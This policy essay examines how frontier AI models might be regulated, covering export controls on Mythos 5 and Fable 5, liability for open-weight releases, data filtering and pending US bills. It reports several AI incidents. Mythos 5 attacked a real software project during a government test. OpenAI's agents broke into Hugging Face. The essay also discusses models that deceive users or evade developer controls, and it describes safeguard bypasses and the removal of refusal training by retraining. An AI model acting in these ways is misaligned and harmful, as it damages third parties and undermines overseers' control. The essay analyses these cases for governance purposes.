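The comparison with drugs fails at the point of use, because approval for Mythos 5 covers a whole organisation, whose staff may use it for many tasks. Vetting the recipient also does not prevent harm that nobody requested. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's exercise in July, even though AISI was a trusted tester.

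The first version of the order was even less like a prescription because it sorted people by nationality, which is a crude guide to who will misuse a model. It excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers but allowed any American with an account, including criminals. The list of 26 June was a clear improvement because it named organisations and let their foreign employees use the model too.

### Grading a bypass

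Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer. This is marginal risk applied to a single bypass.
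- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same method unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the bypass into a real attack. A method that works on the first try scores high, and one that takes many skilled attempts scores low.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the method. One that is already circulating online scores high.

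The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the bypass could cause trouble. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because Anthropic's own officials described it as relatively simple.

The way an assessor combines the scores could decide the result. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and a bypass that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, 1, 3 and 3. The scores add up to 7 out of 12, which looks fairly serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems more sensible for the first criterion, because a useless trick does not become dangerous when everyone knows it. Adding makes more sense for the last two, because a powerful method that is hard to find today may be widely available online next month.

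The proposal's obvious weakness is that the companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to. Capability gain matters most but is the easiest score to dispute, because it depends on which rival models the assessor picks and how hard the assessor tries to get the same result from them. Officials or independent testers should be able to repeat the comparison. Four members of Congress from both parties wanted the same kind of evidence about the June order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the ability that worried the Commerce Department, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

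### What the government judged in practice

Lutnick's first letter named the two models, which lawyers found unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. A Fable 5 user never receives the weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat remote access as a release of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

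The order fitted the complaint badly, partly because it was issued under export control law. That law determines who may receive a technology, so the order restricted foreigners' access, although the reported problem was a flaw in a filter. The Food and Drug Administration faced a similar difficulty when a court held that it could not ban electric shock devices for one use alone. Anthropic wants Congress to create a clear legal process for blocking unsafe releases, and the idea has since appeared in federal bills.

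The terms on which the models came back are a better guide to what officials objected to.

| | On 9 June | On 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Shared by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No announced change |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Classifiers with a wide safety margin | The same approach, with a new classifier and more false alarms |
| Access to Fable 5 | The public | The public |
| Access to Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners in the US and abroad | US organisations that the government had approved, with talks about adding others |
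| Anthropic's commitments | Voluntary cooperation with the government | Specific promises, with a threat to restore the controls |

Under those promises, Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These terms resemble a negligence judgment more than a finding that a product is defective, because they concern how carefully the company behaves after release. They also fit the officials' complaint that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

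The government condemned two models by name, then accepted the same underlying model with a better filter, a list of approved customers and a more cooperative developer. Andrew Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, sees this as part of a wider shift. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he argues that regulators are asking less often whether a model should exist and more often who should have access to it, on what conditions and for what purposes.

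Other developers were already adjusting. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did so at the government's request and called it a short-term step. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process for sharing models before release. All these measures depended on the developer controlling access to the model. Anthropic could switch off both models in an evening and add a classifier before restoring access because customers had never held the weights.

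## What changes when anyone can download the model?

According to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download, retrain and run. By doing so, it gave up the power to switch the model off.

### What the developer can no longer do

A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse, correct flaws and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves. If the developer discovers the problem after release, it can retrain a model it hosts, direct users to support or suspend accounts, but if it has published the weights, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

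The developer may also give away abilities it never found. A little retraining, or better software around a model, can raise its performance sharply, and people may work out how only after release. The developer can respond by adding a filter if it hosts the model, but it can't impose one on copies people have already downloaded.

The developer of an open-weight model can reliably limit what people do with it in only two ways, by choosing what goes into the weights and by choosing whether and when to publish them. A company that hosts a model can often make up for a mistake in either decision with filters or access rules.

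Other companies may still have some control. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. Zhang Fengjing (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the minimum cost of running it at 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and Willison (2026) counted seven providers on the day the weights came out. Each could filter requests and keep logs. But an attacker can choose the least careful host, and a well-funded criminal group could buy the hardware.

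### When someone else has changed the model

If a user retrains a model and then does harm with it, the developer will say that the user made a different product. Section 402A includes a version of this defence, because it applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

The best-known cases about altered products involve factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design, because a manufacturer need not build a machine that nobody can abuse. New York makes an exception if the manufacturer deliberately designed the product to work without its safety feature. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

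A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is a little like that safety gate, and a user can remove it by retraining. The exception for removable safety features fits this situation more closely than *Robinson*, which would seem to protect the developer. Developers publish weights partly so that people can retrain them, and they know from published research how easily retraining removes refusals. In a state where courts consider foreseeability, the developer would therefore have a weak defence.

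The defence is stronger if the user added a new danger. If a group trains a model on its own secret laboratory records, and the model learns to do something dangerous that it could not do at release, the group created that danger. Refusal training, by contrast, usually hides an ability without removing it, so a user who removes the training only exposes an ability that was already in the model the developer published. A court could ask how much data and expertise the user had to supply.

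The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 is stricter. The developer stops being the legal manufacturer only if it proves that someone else changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. A modification does not count if the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" it.

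For open-weight models, that last phrase could remove almost all of the defence, because every developer knows that publishing weights enables retraining. A court could read it more narrowly and ask whether the developer should have expected this particular kind of change. That reading seems more sensible, since otherwise the developer would have to answer even for the group with the secret records. Even if the developer is the manufacturer, the injured person would still have to show that the model was defective, and courts would consider whether the developer had tested what happens when someone removes the safeguards by retraining.

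### Does it matter that the model was free?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, thinks donors of code or models should have to take reasonable care like anyone else. Some people assume that a developer who gives a model away cannot be liable for it. Choi traces this idea to charitable immunity, a discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits over injuries they caused. In earlier work on open-source software, Choi compared donated code with donated food and blood. The common law gave donors of food and blood no special treatment, and legislatures later added limited protections.

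The essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, objects that ideas about reasonable care come mostly from the practices of closed developers, so an open developer may have no clear way to comply and may decide not to publish. The objection is fair, because nobody can monitor the users of a downloaded model. But it is a better argument for a separate standard of care for open releases than for exempting them from any standard. Such a standard could require developers to retrain the model as an attacker would and test the result before publishing.

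### Why the riskier release can be cheaper

Even a rule on alteration that favors victims doesn't help those who cannot show which model the attacker used. Showing this is harder when the attacker used a downloaded copy than when they used a logged API, so Ramakrishnan worries that developers can gain by choosing the riskier form of release.

Suppose a hosted model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and the victims could prove the connection 80% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer's expected liability is $8 million. Suppose also that publishing the weights would raise the chance of an attack to 3% but lower the chance of proving the connection to 10%. Publishing would then triple the expected harm, from $10 million to $30 million, but reduce the developer's expected liability to $3 million.

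Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can treat the choice of a riskier release as careless. If juries would find the developer careless in 30% of the hosted cases and 90% of the open ones, it would expect to pay $2.4 million if it hosts the model and $2.7 million if it publishes it. Publishing would no longer save money, but the developer would still pay for less than a tenth of the harm from publishing.

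Courts sometimes relax the rules on proof. Women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, could not tell which company had made the pills, so in 1980 the Supreme Court of California let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. This approach would work poorly for AI because the DES manufacturers all sold essentially the same drug, while one AI model might have helped an attacker and another might have been useless.

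### Leaving the danger out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a safer design would have to keep the model from gaining the dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing certain biology texts from a model's training data.

Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and cleared those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the documents. A small AI classifier then read the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain dangerous knowledge. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

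They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test that did not show the choices together. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

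The more important test was whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The researchers retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the leading alternatives to filtering, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

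This is good evidence that a safer design for open-weight models is feasible, at least for some dangers, but it has limits:

- **Cost to an attacker.** The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could do far more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the harder thing to obtain. The biology dataset and tests they used had reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.
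- **Looking things up.** When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Another safeguard helped here, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.
- **Scale.** The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts. They did not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
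- **Type of danger.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has worked poorly against tendencies such as producing abusive text.

The last limit probably matters most for cybersecurity. The skills that let a model find software flaws overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so a filter that removed them might also ruin the model's ability to program. A court looking for a reasonable alternative design might therefore find one for a model with dangerous knowledge of virology but not for one with dangerous hacking skills. In 2026, Ramakrishnan still judged that research on robust safeguards for open models had not succeeded.

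O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could also connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to whatever texts they have.

### Publishing in stages

Developers can also release a model in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones because of concerns about misuse. Z.AI followed a similar plan when it gradually released GLM-5.3. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that policymakers are wrong to treat AI as simply open or closed, since a developer can share some components and withhold others.

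A staged release can provide some of the benefits of openness without making the weights public. Researchers who study how a model works internally usually need its weights, and a developer can give them a copy under contract. Staging can also give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model. But publishing the weights at the last stage is as irreversible as publishing them immediately, so the delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to test the model or strengthen defences.

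### How the marginal-risk test has aged

In December 2023 the policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) called the evidence that open models added risk "quite limited". In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An assessor should:

1. identify the threat, including who would attack and how
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models
3. list the defences already in place
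4. look for evidence of what open models add
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

The procedure is still sound, but the models it assesses have changed. In 2024 an assessor might have compared a chatbot's advice with a web search. By 2026 some models could find and exploit software flaws themselves, which no search engine does. A reassuring result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a model like K3.

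*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests, but not Claude Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. K3 may still have added risk, because Fable 5's filters would refuse many of an attacker's requests. The assessor should compare K3 with what an attacker could get from Fable 5, and with the best open-weight model already published.

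### The dispute over Kimi K3

The public debate over K3 was mostly about economics. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had just joined OpenAI when Moonshot announced the model in mid-July. He praised K3 but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free models discourage companies from investing in new ones. He also thought such models were effectively ungovernable, and that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Ball personally supports open models but works for a company that competes with them.

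Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds* on the blog Truth on the Market, replied that a commodity is not communism. Companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of commercial rivals. Stout also thought Ball could not claim both that the best models remain valuable and that free ones will destroy the reason to build them. But both claims can be true if a new model is very valuable for only six months before a free one catches up.

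On security, Stout wanted governments to police access to hosted models and leave published weights alone. The White House had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which here means training it on Fable's answers. Ball doubted that copying could explain K3's quality, according to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026). If the accusation is true, Anthropic was best placed to notice the suspicious accounts. Stout added that US trade sanctions on Moonshot would not stop an American from downloading K3.

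This is a good answer to the complaint about copying, but it does not address Ball's point about governability. Better security at Anthropic would not stop a criminal who already has K3. Stout also argues, more relevantly, that open models are cheap enough to run on billions of devices, where they could detect phishing and review logs. That may work for cybersecurity, because defenders can repair software quickly. It is less reassuring for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program.

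The industry largely supported open weights. Zhang Fengjing counted 133 organisations that had signed a letter by 28 July urging Washington not to restrict them too early. The signatories included OpenAI, despite Ball's criticism, but not Anthropic.

### Fit to host but not to publish

A model can be acceptable as a hosted service and unfit for open release if its safety depends on filters, vetted users or the ability to correct mistakes. Being able to correct mistakes matters even when testers have found nothing wrong.

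Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, which would cause $500 million of harm a year. If the developer hosts the model, it would discover and block the ability after three months, so the expected harm is $12.5 million. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm would continue for four years, until defences catch up, and the expected harm is $200 million. Suppose publishing also brings $25 million a year in extra benefits, such as privacy, lower prices and independent research, or $100 million over the four years. Publishing then adds $187.5 million of expected harm for $100 million of benefit, so the developer should host the model instead.

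Developers often argue that a rival will soon publish something similar anyway. If a rival did so after one year, this release would be responsible for only one year of harm, or $50 million, and only one year of the extra benefits, or $25 million. Publishing would still add more harm ($37.5 million) than benefit ($25 million).

Better evidence could change the verdict. Publishing breaks even when the chance of a hidden danger is about 5%. Suppose the developer first hosted the model for a year, and a year of use would reveal nine in ten such dangers. If none appeared, the chance would fall from 10% to about 1%, well below the break-even point. Waiting would cost $25 million in lost benefits. Ordinary use would reveal little about dangers that appear only after retraining, so the developer would also have to spend that year attacking the model's weights to look for them.

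## Do AI laws act on models, uses or developers?

No US law requires a developer to host a model for any length of time before publishing its weights. Legislators who wanted such a rule could apply it to particular uses of AI, to models with certain properties, or to the companies that build the most powerful models.

Lawmakers have to choose among models, uses and developers twice, once for what brings someone under the law and once for what the law requires. For example, a statute might apply to any company that has trained a very large model, and require that company to screen its employees for spies. People who argue about "regulating models" often disagree about only one of these choices.

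### The case for regulating uses

A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum states its position in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Much of the case for this position follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the danger of an output often depends on facts the model never receives. A law against phishing applies to fraudsters whatever software they use, and does not restrict marketing departments. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends that regulation target uses and their effects, and that it use technical proxies only sparingly. Britain has so far left AI to regulators who know their own sectors.

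An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects to deciding in advance how risky a model is from its abilities and test results. It points out that governments don't lock everyone up as a precaution, even though everyone is capable of crime. But governments do check people before letting them fly airliners or handle explosives, and a dangerous model, unlike a dangerous pilot, can be copied many times.

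In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wrote the tort law study, doubt that rules about use can address the most serious dangers. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, the bank or hospital using it will generally be unable to detect or correct the problem, and may itself be deceived.

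Rules about use can also be expensive, because so many people use AI. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write impact assessments and risk plans whenever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or something similar. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their objection is partly to loose drafting, which a narrower definition of "decision" would fix.

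A rule that covers only the companies building on a model may make products less safe. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* summarises a game-theoretic analysis by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and the article's author. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model's developer puts 6 units of effort into safety and a maker of clinical software puts in 4. A new rule requires the software maker to put in at least 4. The developer now knows that the software maker can't do less, so it cuts its own effort to 3. The software maker raises its effort to 5, and the total falls from 10 to 8. In the analysis, well-chosen minimums for both companies could raise safety and sometimes left both better off. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't show how often real companies behave this way.

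### The case for regulating models

Oli Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (August 2026) that Britain should add rules for the most powerful models to its existing rules about use, much as traffic law governs driving while other rules require seat belts in every car. The government can ask a few developers once to make their models resist jailbreaks, or it can ask thousands of their customers, who have neither the expertise nor the access to do so. Ritchie also thinks that only the developer can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children.

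Britain's AISI can find such a problem, but it can't make a developer fix the problem or even hand over a model for testing. Ritchie would legally require the testing and risk management that most leading developers have already promised, and would add powers to limit access to models and perhaps to block some altogether.

Developers might then stop confiding in AISI, for fear that the regulator would use what they said. Ritchie takes this risk seriously and would keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on sharing information. Another objection is that a virus made abroad with a banned model would still reach Britain, which would have given up a tool that might help find a cure. Ritchie thinks this is persuasive where defending is easier than attacking, but not for pandemics, because making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. An attacker can try again if a virus fails,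 but people are in serious trouble if a vaccine doesn't protect them right away. The objection also doesn't apply to a ban on a model that endangers British children, since that harm doesn't depend on what other countries allow.

Deciding which models the law covers is harder. Legislators usually set a threshold for the number of calculations used in training. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, and cites a projection that 239 models will exceed the higher figure by 2030. A threshold can also miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming because it had learned to reason before answering, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 calculations. Someone also has to decide whether to count failed training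 runs, or the calculations used to produce artificial training data.

A law could instead list the dangerous abilities it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities, and that many of them are still hard to define or measure.

### The case for regulating developers

They propose covering companies, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They compare drugs with banking. A manufacturer can do little to make a pill riskier once it has left the factory, so drug law can reasonably start from the product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. A hosted AI service is more like the bank, because the developer can weaken its monitoring or change a filter at any time.

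A law that regulates companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. It might also own a very capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each could pass a test alone, but together they might help someone build a biological weapon. The law also wouldn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one, because the company would report regularly on any new abilities it had found in any of its systems.

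A developer could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The more worrying objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. The problem seems close, since Kimi K3 was perhaps six months behind the best closed models when Moonshot let anyone download it.

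Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours aiming policy at developers, partly because product law handles trade-offs badly. A company can't escape an injury claim by pointing to the other people it has helped. Leicht's point is weaker for design claims, because a jury that compares designs considers the usefulness a safer design would lose.

I think company-based rules are limited as a way to judge a model. They can make sure that somebody has tested it and reported the results, but an official still needs a standard for deciding which results are unacceptable.

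### What the enacted laws require

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It bans a few practices, such as building face-recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test and secure it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models based on their capabilities.

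The Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. It can also accept a developer's promise to fix the problem and make it binding. European law therefore lets officials seek to remove a whole model from the market, but gives them several milder remedies to try first.

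The two kinds of rule do not always fit together well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident" when they added the rules for models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Commission guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but the institute notes that it does not bind companies or courts.

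The main American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and disclose serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the disclosure deadline to 72 hours, as the trade site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

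A model's size determines which developers these laws cover, and a company's revenue determines who has the heaviest duties, but the laws mostly require paperwork about how the company manages risk. None of them sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, so a developer could release a dangerous model and still comply if it followed its own framework and described the risks honestly.

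### What happened to "unreasonable risk"

California came close to such a standard in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling such harm.

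Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. New York's legislature took a similar approach in June 2025, when it passed a version of RAISE that barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53, which never had one.

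SB 53 kept the idea of a very large harm, defining catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. These thresholds determine what developers must assess and disclose, but a developer may still release a model whose potential harm exceeds them.

By dropping the prohibition, New York and California gave up a rule that could stop a release before it hurt anyone. The loss matters less after an injury, because negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so victims can still sue over a reckless release. Opponents of the prohibition could fairly say that "unreasonable" gave developers little guidance, although every manufacturer works under a similar standard.

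### What counts as a defect in the new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, a question US courts have not yet settled. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

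Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates after selling it can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves unfixed. This rule suits hosted models well because their providers can keep updating them. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist's open model would qualify, but one whose weights a company publishes to win customers might not.

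Under the European rules, injured people must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a somewhat similar malfunction rule for negligence, but it concerns the developer's care rather than the product.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges* explains that it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm. The developer would be the main defendant. A deployer would face similar liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, so a clinic that ran a chatbot as its developer intended would usually avoid this liability. According to Law360's *Senate Panel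 Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have since gone further and want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures makes the model itself the product. Yet most of the evidence it tells courts to consider concerns what surrounds the weights:

- whether a person could realistically monitor the model and stop it in time
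- whether the developer checked users' identities, limited their requests and watched for misuse
- whether it protected the weights from theft
- whether it tested the model independently, including after someone had tried to remove the safeguards

Two companies could therefore offer identical weights, and a court could find one product defective and the other sound. The court would call the model defective, but it would be judging the deployment and the developer's conduct. This wording is practical because a jury could hear about monitoring and security without the difficulty of classifying them as "design". But people might wrongly take a verdict against one company's careless service as proof that nobody should use the model.

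The Future of Life Institute would also make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and let courts draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Developers would then have less reason to discard evidence of danger, though they might still avoid running tests that could reveal it. Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause a harm would each be liable for all of it, so a victim could be compensated without first working out which company's mistake mattered most. The companies could then recover shares from one another.

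### Who could block a model?

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The order does not require developers to get permission, so when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Anthropic's models ten days later, it had to rely on export controls.

The main bill before Congress would create a power specifically for this purpose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Politico made Anthropic's rival draft public in October.

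| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale | None |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The developer |
| Burden of proof | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Commerce must persuade the judge, who owes it no deference | None |
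| Appeal | Federal trial court in Washington, then the appeals court there | By default, the same appeals court | Nothing to appeal |

Both bills cover only certain kinds of disaster. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists three in Anthropic's draft: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or assault that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Neither power would apply to a chatbot that slowly made thousands of users ill, because the harm would not come from a single incident of these kinds.

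The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary suspend a model entirely or restrict it for particular people, purposes or channels of access. The Secretary can also make an order apply only while a named safeguard is missing. This flexibility avoids the problem the Food and Drug Administration had with electric shock devices. The order must describe any fix that would remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, so a model can't stay banned merely because nobody reconsidered the order.

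Orders would also cover retrained versions and later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, which would make it harder to evade a ban by renaming the model. But the orders would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else could keep running a downloaded copy.

In routine assessments, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a separate test. They would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the risk-utility test but compares the model with having no model at all, so a very useful model could pass without a cheap filter that would remove most of the danger. A better standard would also require any safeguard that is worth its cost.

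The bill treats marginal risk more carefully. It ignores information that is already public in much the same form, but only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could not excuse a dangerous answer just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. This would make it harder for each release to make the next one look harmless. But officials might block a model even if withdrawing it would make nobody safer.

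### Judge first or block first?

Anthropic's draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

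Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but still allow rules that protect children. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary view. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. No court could review the evidence until there was a final order, and a judge could then overturn that order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so if Commerce had used this power instead, the episode could have ended before any judge looked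 at Amazon's findings.

Waiting for a judge to hear the case may take too long, however, if the danger is already present. The cost of acting early depends on how much the order stops. The imaginary chatbot from earlier is worth $800 million a year after subtracting its harms, so suspending it for 45 days would cost about $99 million. If the feared disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the suspension is worthwhile only if it has at least a 10% chance of preventing it. But if the Secretary could remove the same danger by blocking only the uses that provide a tenth of the chatbot's value, the order would cost about $10 million, and a 1% chance would be enough.
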